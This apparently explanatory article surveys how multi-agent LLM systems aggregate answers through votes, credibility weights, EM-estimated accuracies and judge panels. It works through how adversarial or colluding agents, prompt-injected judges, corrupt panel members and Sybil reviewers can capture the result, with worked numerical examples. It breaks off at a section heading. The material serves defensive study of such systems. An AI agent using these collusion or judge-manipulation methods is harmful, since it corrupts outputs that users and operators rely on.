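# Credibility Scoring and Attack-Resistant Judges for Choosing Among Answers from Several AI Agents

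## How a group of models chooses one answer, and where an adversary can sit

Systems built on large language models often put one question to several models, or to several copies of one model, and then reduce the answers to one. They do this because a model that usually solves a kind of problem will sometimes get it wrong, and the others may not make the same mistake. The system can take a plain vote, give some models' answers more weight than others, or have another model, acting as a judge, read the answers and choose one. In every case, someone who controls one of the models or one of the scores may be able to change the group's result. Credibility scores, which set how much each model's answer counts, and judges built to withstand manipulation are attempts to prevent this.

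### From one question to one answer

Here, an *agent* is an instance of a language model that answers the question and may exchange messages with other instances. In an example from *MiniRep* (2026), by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, ten agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the squares gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). In the first phase ("propose"), each agent works alone and returns an answer, perhaps with an explanation. In the second ("debate"), which many systems skip, agents read one another's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds. In the third ("decide"), the system turns the ten answers into one.

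The *topology* is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's answer, while in a chain each agent reads only its neighbours' answers. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns many answers or scores into one result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives the simplest such rule as y = V(y₁, …, y_N), where yᵢ is agent i's answer and V returns the most frequent one. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one system that votes on text responses but averages numerical scores. Other rules weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence or by its record on earlier questions.

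A system can also hand the decision to a *judge*, a language model that scores candidate answers or chooses among them. In a *panel of judges*, a second aggregation rule combines the scores of several judges into one. Some systems add a further step after giving the answer. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) give the final answer a reward between −1 and 1, divide that reward among the agents according to how much each contributed, and adjust every agent's weight for the next question.

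A plain vote outperformed debate on average when Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. These are small models, but voting also accounted for most of the gain in a check with a 32-billion-parameter model. This matters for security because each message channel gives an attacker another way in, and on average the channels in these tests added no accuracy beyond a vote on the agents' first answers.

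### Scoring an answer and scoring its author

A judge that works through the algebra and rejects (3, 1) is scoring the answer. The agent that submitted (3, 1) can also have a score, based for example on a log showing that it solved 95 of its last 100 problems. A score for an agent is a *credibility score*, and a credibility score based on the agent's behaviour on past tasks is a *reputation*.

Scoring agents by reputation and scoring their answers can lead to different choices. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the circle problem, three malicious agents with high reputations submit (3, 1), while seven others submit (3, −1). An unweighted vote gives the right answer by seven to three. But if the three carry a weight of 0.9 each and the seven a weight of 0.3 each, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. Weighting by reputation fails here because the agents' past conduct poorly predicts their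 conduct on this question. Scoring the answers avoids that error, but it requires a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and a system with such a judge has less need for a group of agents.

### Faulty, adversarial and Byzantine agents

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of bad participant. A *faulty* agent follows the rules but gives wrong answers, through limited ability or a chance error. An *adversarial* agent breaks the rules and tries to make the group answer wrongly, and it may send different messages to different neighbours. A *Byzantine* agent is any agent whose behaviour may be arbitrary, so the term covers both kinds. The word comes from a 1982 problem in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. "Honest" here means only "not adversarial", so an honest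 agent can be wrong.

The other agents cannot tell a faulty agent from an adversarial one, since a miscalculation and a planted error look the same. Their later behaviour can differ. A faulty agent may correct itself after reading a better answer, so Lee and colleagues treat it as Byzantine only for a time. Adversarial agents can *collude*, that is, coordinate their behaviour, and can choose when to act.

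Studies give "Byzantine" agents quite different powers, so a claim of Byzantine robustness holds only for the powers that the study allowed. In the consensus experiments of *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), Byzantine agents can propose any value and adapt to what they have seen, but they cannot send different messages to different recipients, forge identities or suppress messages. Zhang and colleagues let malicious agents behave well for as long as they like before attacking, but limit their number and assume that they always submit something on time.

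### Five votes and five scores

Suppose five agents vote and two of them collude on a wrong answer. If the three honest agents all find the right answer, it wins by three to two. If the honest agents give three different answers, each gets one vote and the colluders win with 40% of the votes. If two honest agents are right and the third makes a different mistake from the colluders, the right answer ties with the colluders' answer at two votes each. Colluders who can see the honest answers before voting can break this tie by switching to the third agent's wrong answer, which then wins by three to two.

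In general, the right answer wins only if the agents who found it outnumber the colluders plus any honest agents who made the colluders' chosen mistake. For the same number of honest errors, yes-or-no questions are therefore easier to attack, because every honest error adds a vote for the colluders' answer, whereas errors on a question with many possible answers can scatter. Scattering also helps when there is no attacker. Choi and colleagues prove that, for agents who answer independently from the same beliefs, a large enough vote almost surely finds the right answer if it is the single most likely one, even when its probability is far below one half. But letting an answer win with less than half the votes can also help colluders. When few honest agents find the right answer, a small bloc that votes together can beat a larger number of honest agents whose votes are split.

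Averaging can also fail because one bad judge can change which answer wins. If five judges each give an answer a score of 4, the mean is 4. If one of them reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 16/5 = 3.2, and a rival answer that all five scored at 3.5 now comes first. The median would have stayed at 4. Changing one of n scores by an amount d moves the mean by d/n, so a bigger panel reduces a single bad judge's effect but never removes it. If the scale has no enforced limits, that judge can move the mean by any amount.

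A judge's score can be wrongly recorded as zero even without an attacker. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels in which the software records zeros on every attribute whenever it cannot parse a judge's output. Across 13 judges, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the rate for the smallest judge reached 33% on the second benchmark's multilingual prompts. A system that averages these scores penalises some answers for the judge's formatting errors.

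### Four positions for an attacker

An adversary's most obvious position is as the *author of a candidate answer*. The attacker can submit a wrong answer and hope it wins votes. If a judge picks the answer, the attacker can also write the text to influence the judge, for instance by *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges could be manipulated both when they scored answers one at a time and when they compared two.

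As a *sender of messages*, an attacker acts earlier, by influencing what the other agents will answer. A persuasive false argument can turn an honest vote into a wrong one before anyone counts it. The attacker can also attach a false confidence to its own message, so Lee and colleagues make each receiving agent score the answers it receives and ignore the sender's own rating. An attacker can also keep the agents from agreeing at all. Berdoz and colleagues had agents try to settle on one number, and counted a run as successful only if all honest agents ended on a value that one of them had proposed at the start. Without any Byzantine agent, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. When the experimenters added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, success fell further. The large majority of failures were runs that timed out, and agents rarely agreed on a corrupted value. A system that must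 return an answer by a deadline therefore needs a rule for timeouts, such as a vote on the agents' answers at that point.

An adversary who is a *member of a panel of judges* can mark a favoured candidate up or a rival down, as in the calculation above, without writing an answer. Networks that pay participants according to their scores give it a clear motive to do so. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) considers evaluators who manipulate their scores to bias both the consensus and the rewards.

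The fourth position is the *source of the feedback* that updates credibility scores. Corrupting it doesn't affect the current answer, but it changes how much each agent counts in later ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a live protocol that records identities and customer feedback for AI agents on public blockchains. Almost any address can leave feedback without proving that it has dealt with the agent. For the median agent, one maximal rating was enough to lift the average above 90 out of 100. The median cost was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the two other chains. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as *Sybils*, meaning many identities under one party's control. They inferred this control from shared sources of funding. Removing the flagged feedback left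 86.8% of rated agents on one chain with no valid feedback.

One agent can hold several of these positions at once. In a group whose members rate one another, every agent is an author, a sender and a judge. The positions still need separate defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control placed at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another, and the same applies to these positions. For example, taking the median of a panel's scores protects against a few corrupt judges, but not against a candidate answer whose wording misleads all of them.

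### Why a corrupted majority looks like an honest one

Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. The three may be honest and B a planted error, or the three may have colluded to plant A as the wrong answer, outnumbering the two honest agents. The list of answers is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the list must choose the same answer in both, and will be wrong in one of them.

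A longer history of answers does not remove the difficulty. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) considered people rating a large set of items, with reliable raters in the minority. Dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but shuffle which item gets which rating, forming a second group that is just as internally consistent but favours different items. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant describe a statistical version of the problem. When half the data are fake, the fake half can have the same distribution as the real half except for a large shift in the mean, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. For yes-or-no votes, Acharya and colleagues also say that corrupted voters must make up less than half of the total.

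Even past that limit, the ratings still contain some information. If a fraction α of the raters is reliable, and reliable raters roughly agree, they form a cluster containing a share α of all raters. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, there are at most four clusters to consider, and one of them contains the reliable raters. To choose among the clusters, Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate a few randomly chosen items and keep the cluster that agrees best with the manager's ratings. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the number of raters or the total number of items. The manager rates only after everyone else has submitted, so nobody can fit their ratings to the manager's.

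For language models, the outside information can take several forms. The operator can check the current answer directly by running a program against a test that the attacker did not write. The operator can also check the agent with labelled questions, whose answers are already known, but this helps only if the agent behaves the same way on questions without labels. A trusted judge can check either the answer or the agent, within its competence. Ebrahimi and colleagues rely heavily on a judge in teams where three of five agents are adversarial. When they replaced the judge GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 (3B), their best team's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by 54%. They acknowledge that with a strong enough judge, it might work better to give the judge the task outright.

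In their experiments on the same mathematics problems, an unweighted vote also beat their credibility-weighted method, even though adversaries held the majority. The adversaries were ordinary models prompted to mislead, and they sometimes switched to the correct answer after reading messages from the others. This result doesn't break the one-half limit, because the limit concerns what a determined majority can do, and prompted models are often weaker opponents.

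The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) finds adversarial annotators from responses alone, without outside information, but it assumes that honest annotators err independently given the true label and that adversaries do not see the honest responses. Debate breaks the second assumption because agents see each other's answers. The first is doubtful for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same wrong option on 97% of the four-option questions that both got wrong, compared with the one third expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models answering a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on its test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the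 questions.

Judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. A group can therefore produce a confident majority for a wrong answer even without an adversary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the "shared-error floor" as the probability that all models agree on the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these shared errors.

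### Accuracy with and without the attacker

*Clean accuracy* is the share of questions a system answers correctly when no adversarial agent takes part. *Attacked accuracy* is the same share with adversarial agents present. Clean accuracy alone doesn't measure robustness. The drop from clean to attacked accuracy is also inadequate on its own, because a rule that ignores every agent and always picks option A on a multiple-choice test has no drop. Attacked accuracy alone doesn't show how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

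Zhang and colleagues report both figures for their reputation method, MiniRep, and compare it with seven other aggregation methods. Ten agents worked through 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). Every method received the same stored answers, so differences in the results come from how each method aggregated them. Three of the ten agents were compromised in the attacked runs, and the figures for those runs are averages over 112 combinations of attack, team and choice of compromised agents.

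| Task | Clean: best rival | Clean: MiniRep | Attacked: best rival | Attacked: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, programs passing | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, partial-credit score | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

On mathematics, MiniRep leads both with and without attackers. On programming, it trails without attackers and leads by 0.23 points with them, but its own score is higher with attackers than without, which suggests that gaps of this size are mostly noise. That lead is therefore weak evidence for choosing MiniRep when attacks are expected. A smaller drop under attack also doesn't always mean a higher final score. In one emotion-labelling condition, MiniRep lost 2.00 points to the attack and a rival called Beta lost 2.44, yet Beta still finished ahead, 35.83% to 33.00%, because it had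 started higher. An average over 112 conditions also understates the harm a real attacker could do, since an attacker who knows the system can pick the condition in which it does worst.

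## Weighting votes by each agent's estimated accuracy

A plain vote counts an agent that is right 90% of the time the same as one that is right 60% of the time. A designer who knows those accuracies can do better by giving the more accurate agent more weight. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best weights in 1982 for two-option questions where the agents err independently. Weighting makes a group more accurate as long as every agent keeps behaving as it did when the designer measured it, but it can also give a single agent full control of the result.

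### The log-odds weight

Take a question with two options, A and B, that are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Agent i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever option is correct. A vote for A from this agent is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if A is right as it is if B is right. The ratio is 9 for an agent with an accuracy of 0.9, and 1.5 for one with an accuracy of 0.6. If the agents err independently once the right answer is fixed, the ratios multiply. The odds in favour of A are the product of the ratios of everyone who voted for A, divided by the same product for B. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and gives each vote the weight

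wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The option with the larger total is more likely to be correct, so no other rule using the same votes and accuracies can be right more often. An agent that guesses at random has a weight of zero. An agent that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because its vote for A is evidence for B.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for questions with K options. If an agent with accuracy pᵢ spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong options, it chooses each with probability (1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1), and its vote gets a weight of log((K − 1)pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). An accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41 with two options and 1.50 with four (in natural logarithms), since independent agents seldom choose the same wrong option by chance. To spread the errors evenly, Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels before asking. Shuffling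 removes any bias towards a particular letter, but several models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer, so independence remains a separate assumption. When all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and an unweighted vote is the best rule.

### One strong agent and four weak ones

Suppose five agents answer two-option questions, one with an accuracy of 0.9 and the other four with 0.6 each. The strong agent has a weight of 2.20 and each weak agent 0.41. The weak agents' combined weight is 1.62, so the weighted vote always returns the strong agent's answer, even when all four disagree with it. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain majority vote.

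Suppose an attacker now takes over the strong agent and makes it always answer wrongly, while its weight stays at 2.20. The weighted vote is then always wrong, but a plain majority is still right whenever at least three of the four weak agents are, which happens 48% of the time.

The problem is less severe with more answer options. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 1.50, so three weak agents who agree can outvote the strong one if the fourth weak agent doesn't side with it. The four-option figures below assume that honest errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, that the attacker chooses without seeing the other votes, and that a coin toss settles ties.

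| | Clean: weighted | Clean: plain vote | Attacked: weighted | Attacked: plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 90% | 79% | 0% | 48% |
| Four options | 93% | 88% | 36% | 67% |

In both rows, the weights lower accuracy under attack by more than they raise clean accuracy. According to Ai and colleagues, one agent completely dominates the vote when its weight is at least the sum of all the others'. If the other four agents are each 60% accurate, an agent reaches that point at 83.5% accuracy on two-option questions, but only at 99.3% on four-option ones. Designers introduce credibility weights partly to prevent any single agent from deciding the outcome, but weights chosen purely for accuracy can let one agent do so.

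Capping the weights helps a little. If the strong agent in the two-option case counts as much as three weak agents, instead of 5.4, it needs at least one weak agent to agree with it to win. Accuracy without an attack drops only from 90% to 89%, and accuracy under attack rises from zero to 13%.

The log-odds formula also gives the strong agent a smaller weight once the designer allows for corruption. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has been taken over, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low for it to dominate. When that chance is between about 23% and 44%, the formula gives the same decisions as a plain majority. The mistake in the example is therefore treating a measured accuracy as a guarantee about the next question. However, the chance of corruption is hard to estimate, and it varies by agent because an attacker who can choose a target will pick the one with the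 most weight.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The simplest way to estimate pᵢ is to give each agent questions with known answers and measure the fraction it gets right. Often nobody has the answers, but in 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates from their responses alone. It assumes that every question has a hidden right answer, that each agent has fixed error rates, and that agents err independently given the right answer. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified "one-coin" version for questions with two options, in which each agent has a single accuracy.

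With the right answers in hand, the accuracies would be easy to count, and with the accuracies in hand, the log-odds rule would give the probable answers. The method, called *expectation-maximisation* (EM), alternates between the two:

1. Guess the right answers, for instance by taking the majority's answer to each question.
2. Set each agent's accuracy to the share of questions on which it agrees with the guesses.
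3. Using those accuracies, compute the probability that each option is right on each question.
4. Set each agent's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, then go back to step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and on one question the first agent votes for A and the other two vote for B. The odds are 4 for A against 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for B, so A is right with probability 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64. Step 4 then adds 0.64 to the first agent's tally and 0.36 to each of the others'.

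The method helps most when a few agents are good and many are poor. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd in which a few workers are always right and the rest guess. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd's size, majority vote ends up no better than guessing, while the error of their version of the Dawid–Skene method shrinks exponentially in a power of the crowd's size. They also describe a case where majority vote does better. Half the workers are good at a common type of question and guess on a rare type, and the other half do the reverse. The method gives most of the weight to the first half and gets many of the rare questions wrong, because a single accuracy per worker can't capture how accuracy varies by question type.

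Another ambiguity arises with two options, because reversing every right answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that the average accuracy is above one half. If adversaries pull the true average below that, the method returns the reversed answers.

### Nine small models as a jury

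Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested the one-coin method on nine language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their 1,560 questions came from four benchmarks and were mostly multiple-choice, with 120 arithmetic problems. For each of ten splits of the questions, they ran EM on one half without the answer key to estimate each model's accuracy, then used those fixed estimates to weight the votes on the other half. They tested two versions, one in which each model cast a single vote and one in which it divided its vote among answers according to how often each came up in eight samples.

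| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Weights from EM, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Shares from eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

In the second row, the weights estimated without labels did at least as well as those fitted to labels. The difference was 0.6 points when averaged by question, which could be due to chance. When Rozza and colleagues resampled the questions and refitted both methods, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +2.0 points. So the experiment provides no evidence that labels would have helped, but it doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good.

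The best single model scored 75.0%, so the group needed the vote shares as well as the weights to beat it. Most of the group's lead came from the arithmetic problems, where it scored 20 points higher than that model. On the two largest benchmarks, the group and the model scored about the same. The weights made the most difference on questions where the right answer had some support but wasn't the sole leading answer. A plain vote got 6.2% of these right, while the jury got 55.5%. Overturning majorities this often can be valuable if the weights are sound, but it is dangerous if an attacker has gained some of the weight.

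Rozza and colleagues also prove that the pattern of answers can be enough, in principle, to determine every agent's accuracy. The proof requires at least three options, at least three agents whose accuracy differs from chance, independent errors, and an accuracy for each agent that stays the same from question to question. It rescales accuracy to a skill s that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. How far two agents agree beyond chance depends on the product of their skills. A similar measure for three agents depends on the product of all three skills times (K − 2), so dividing the second measure by the first isolates the third agent's skill. With two options, K − 2 is zero and the calculation fails, which is the reversal problem again.

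The proof doesn't require any agent to be better than chance, but it does assume that the agents err independently. It therefore doesn't contradict the rule that nobody can tell a corrupted majority from an honest one by its answers, because the corrupted majority in that argument colludes.

Even when the answers determine the accuracies, EM can converge to the wrong values. With one answer per model, every split had a second solution that fitted the votes better than the one in the table. This solution gave the strongest models negative weights and was right only about 9% of the time. EM reached it on all ten splits when every accuracy started at 0.3, and on none when they started at 0.6. Small groups were even more fragile. In a variant that counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence, the fit collapsed in 58 of 84 three-model groups, and average accuracy there was 15.8%.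 When EM began from the usual starting point, counting the samples as eight pieces of evidence prevented the collapse in every group tested.

An operator can catch most such failures without labels by comparing the results with a plain vote. On one split, a check that flagged any three-model fit matching the plain vote on fewer than 40% of questions caught 54 of the 58 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26 groups. The check could miss an attacker who mostly votes with the majority.

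### Hostile annotators who act alone

Production systems often use a simpler method than EM, such as a score that rises when an agent agrees with the group and falls when it doesn't. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a rule of this kind that had been used to label shop products for price statistics. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the weight goes up by 0.1 if the annotator voted with the weighted majority and down by 0.1 otherwise, but it always stays between 0 and 2.

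The test used simulated annotators and 1,500 yes-or-no items. Five of the twelve annotators were experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72), and two were adversarial (0.35 to 0.50). These are the shares of labels that each method recovered correctly, averaged over 60 runs:

| Votes per item | Majority | Simple reliability weight | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
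| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The simple weight barely beat the majority because nearly every annotator's weight ended up at the cap of 2. If an annotator agrees with the group more often than not, its weight rises until it reaches the cap, whether it agrees 60% of the time or 95%. The median expert and the median mediocre annotator both finished there. With three votes per item, even the adversarial annotators finished at a median of 1.9, probably because each one's vote made up a third of the consensus that scored it. Their median fell to 0.4 only with seven votes per item. In a second simulation without adversaries, the simple weight and the majority performed practically identically.

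The Dawid–Skene method did much better, but the simulation matched its assumptions that each annotator has a fixed accuracy and votes independently. The adversaries were also mild. One with an accuracy of 0.45 is little worse than a guesser, and the method can make use of a consistently wrong one by reversing its votes. Beskorovainyi concludes that where label accuracy matters, designers should use this kind of estimate or at least a log-odds weight that does not saturate. The results support that advice for adversaries who act alone.

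### Colluders who look like experts

Without labels, an agent gets a high estimated accuracy by agreeing with other agents. This works when the agents are independent, because they have little reason to agree unless they are right. But colluding agents can raise each other's estimated accuracy by agreeing on a wrong answer.

Suppose three honest agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, answer two-option questions alongside two colluders. The colluders toss one coin per question and both give the answer it picks, so they are right half the time and contribute no information. A majority vote among the three honest agents would be right 78% of the time, but a plain majority vote of all five is right only 66% of the time.

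EM makes this worse. If it starts from the majority's answers, the colluders match them on 81.5% of questions and the honest agents on only 68.5%, because the colluders' two identical votes need just one more to form a majority. Each colluder then gets a weight of 1.48 and each honest agent 0.78. The colluders' combined weight is 2.97 and the honest agents' is 2.33, so after one pass the colluders outvote the honest agents on every question. The second pass raises the colluders' estimated accuracy to about 0.90 and lowers the honest agents' to 0.57. EM converges towards a solution that treats the colluders as perfect and the honest agents as guessing, and the group is right 50% of the time.

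More data would not correct the error. The method assumes that agents vote independently, and two independent guessers would almost never agree on every question, so two perfect agents and three guessers fit these votes better than the truth does. Once the colluders have this much weight, they can also stop tossing coins and choose the wrong answer on any question they care about. Two colluders out of five agents are enough to do this, although a plain vote would have given some protection.

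Honest language models that share errors cause a weaker form of the same problem. When two of the nine models in the jury experiment were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they came from the same family and 43.9% if they came from different ones. Both figures were more than ten points higher than they would be if the models erred independently, so picking models from different families did not reduce shared errors in that group. Rozza and colleagues tried adding a "lure", a wrong answer that could attract several agents at once, to their model, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points when each language model contributed eight samples. The jury was also overconfident. It gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.1% but was right 76.9% of the time.

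### Rules based on who agrees with whom

Ai and colleagues use a table of how often each pair of agents agrees, which they call second-order information. This table also requires no labels. One rule of this type is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed for human crowds in 2017. It selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted from the agents' own answers. It works when the crowd shares a bias that an informed minority can recognize as wrong. Ai and colleagues prove that when agents are independent and no worse than chance, this rule gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than a plain vote does.

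Their alternative, *Inverse Surprising Popularity* (ISP), reverses the prediction. For each agent, it estimates how the others would vote if that agent had given a different answer, and it favours options that get more votes than predicted. Suppose four agents choose between two options, where the first two agents are always right and the last two guess. When the vote splits two against two, the surprisingly popular rule picks the guessers' answer, and a plain vote has to break the tie at random. ISP picks the first pair's answer because those two always agree. Overall, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, a plain vote 87.5% and ISP 100%.

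The same example shows how an attacker could exploit ISP. If two colluders who always give the same wrong answer replace the two perfect agents, the agreement table after label shuffling is exactly the same. ISP again chooses the answer of the pair that always agrees, and is now wrong every time.

Ai and colleagues also use the agreement table to estimate accuracies for the log-odds formula. One method, OW-L, finds the accuracies that best reproduce the table. The other, OW-I, treats ISP's answers as correct and counts how often each agent matches them. In the example with three honest agents and two coin-tossing colluders, ISP itself returns the same answers as a plain majority, but the weights from both methods give the colluders control. OW-L rates the colluders as perfect and the honest agents as guessers. OW-I estimates the colluders' accuracy at 81.5%, which gives them enough weight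 to win every question.

On ordinary models with no attacker, these methods give small gains. With one strong model from each of four families, OW-L and OW-I both scored 90.37% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 89.32% for a plain vote. The best of the four models scored 91.02%, but identifying it would have required labels. On the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four chose the same wrong option, a plain vote was right 17.23% of the time, ISP 18.66%, and OW-L and OW-I 24.79%, so weighting helped but still left most of these questions wrong. In the jury experiment, Rozza and colleagues found that OW-L and OW-I ranked the nine models almost correctly but overestimated the accuracy of all of them, by an average of 14 and 10 percentage points respectively. This would be expected if the methods mistook some shared errors for shared knowledge.

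### Modelling the dependence between judges

Another approach drops the independence assumption and estimates how the votes depend on each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. An *Ising model* comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here it makes the probability of a set of votes J₁, …, J_K (1 for yes, 0 for no), given the true label y, proportional to

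exp( Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ ),

where h and W can differ between the two labels. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If the W values are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also has to score pairs of votes, because the way judges agree then carries information about the label.

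Ignoring dependence between judges' votes can reverse a verdict even when the estimate of each judge's error rates is exactly right. In one example with three judges, the first and third nearly always vote alike. On one question, the first votes no and the other two vote yes. A calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the true label is yes. The correct probability is 4%, because this combination of votes almost never occurs when the label is yes. The numbers are artificial, and two of the three judges are usually wrong, but the example isolates the effect of the independence assumption.

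Adding judges does not always improve accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that there are cases where every judge is better than chance, yet a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors at a fixed rate however many judges are added. In these cases, the judges vote as a bloc when the true label is yes, and sometimes the whole bloc votes no. The rule that assumes independence accepts this near-unanimous no. The best rule outputs yes, because such lopsided votes occur only when the label is yes, and its error rate falls to zero as judges are added.

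They also tested the approach with six current models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. None of the methods used labels, and the figures are averages over 20 trials.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same dependence for both labels | Ising, separate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
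| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Accuracy weights alone added one to three points to a plain majority, and modelling the dependence between judges added another seven or eight. This is a much better result than the lure model achieved on the nine-model jury, but the two studies used different tasks, models and methods, so they don't show which difference explains the gap. The Ising approach needs more data because, with separate dependence for each label, it has to estimate 42 values of h and W for six judges and 420 for twenty. It consistently outperformed the independent weights only above a modest number of judges and training items.

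None of these judges was adversarial. In principle, the model could discount two colluders who always vote alike, since a large W can account for their agreement without implying that either is accurate. But the model learns W from past votes, so it would not detect colluders who vote independently while it is learning and together only on the question they want to corrupt.

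## Learning credibility scores from past answers

Weights estimated from the agents' votes alone can favour colluders, because there is no outside evidence of which answers were right. The system of Ebrahimi and colleagues gets that evidence from a judge model and updates the agents' credibility scores after every question. In tests with small models, the scores usually improved the group's accuracy, even with three adversaries among five agents. The improvement depends on how well the judge can grade answers and assign blame.

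### From one answer to the next set of weights

All agents start with the same credibility score, for instance 0.5. The system combines their final answers in one of two ways.

Groups that don't communicate use a *centroid*. The system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It averages the embeddings, weighting each by its author's credibility score, and returns the answer whose embedding is closest in direction to that average. If the group submits only two distinct texts and their embeddings have equal length, this amounts to a weighted vote. If the answers vary more, the method favours one that resembles the others, so adversaries can gain by writing nearly identical wrong answers.

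Groups that communicate use a *coordinator*, a language model that reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the final answer. No formula makes the coordinator follow the scores. In an earlier preprint, Ebrahimi and colleagues stated that they trust the coordinator. The published version omits this statement, but the method still depends on the coordinator being trustworthy.

The judge then gives the final answer a reward between −1 and 1. Each agent also gets a *contribution score*, an estimate of how much it influenced the group's answer, either directly or by changing other agents' minds. The update is

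new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η is the learning rate, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The contribution gives the size of an agent's influence and the reward gives its direction. An agent that talks the others into a wrong answer should have a large contribution, and the negative reward then lowers its score.

Suppose three adversaries always vote for the same wrong answer and two honest agents are always right. If votes are weighted by score and every agent starts at 0.5, the adversaries win by 1.5 to 1.0. A perfect judge blames each adversary for a third of the error, so with η = 0.1 each loses 3.3% of its score per question. After 12 wrong answers, the adversaries' combined weight falls just below 1.0 and the honest agents start winning the vote. Because the whole group receives the same reward, only the contributions can separate good agents from bad ones.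 If the judge gave all five agents a contribution of 0.2 every time, their scores would rise and fall together and the adversaries would keep winning.

### Contributions from Shapley values

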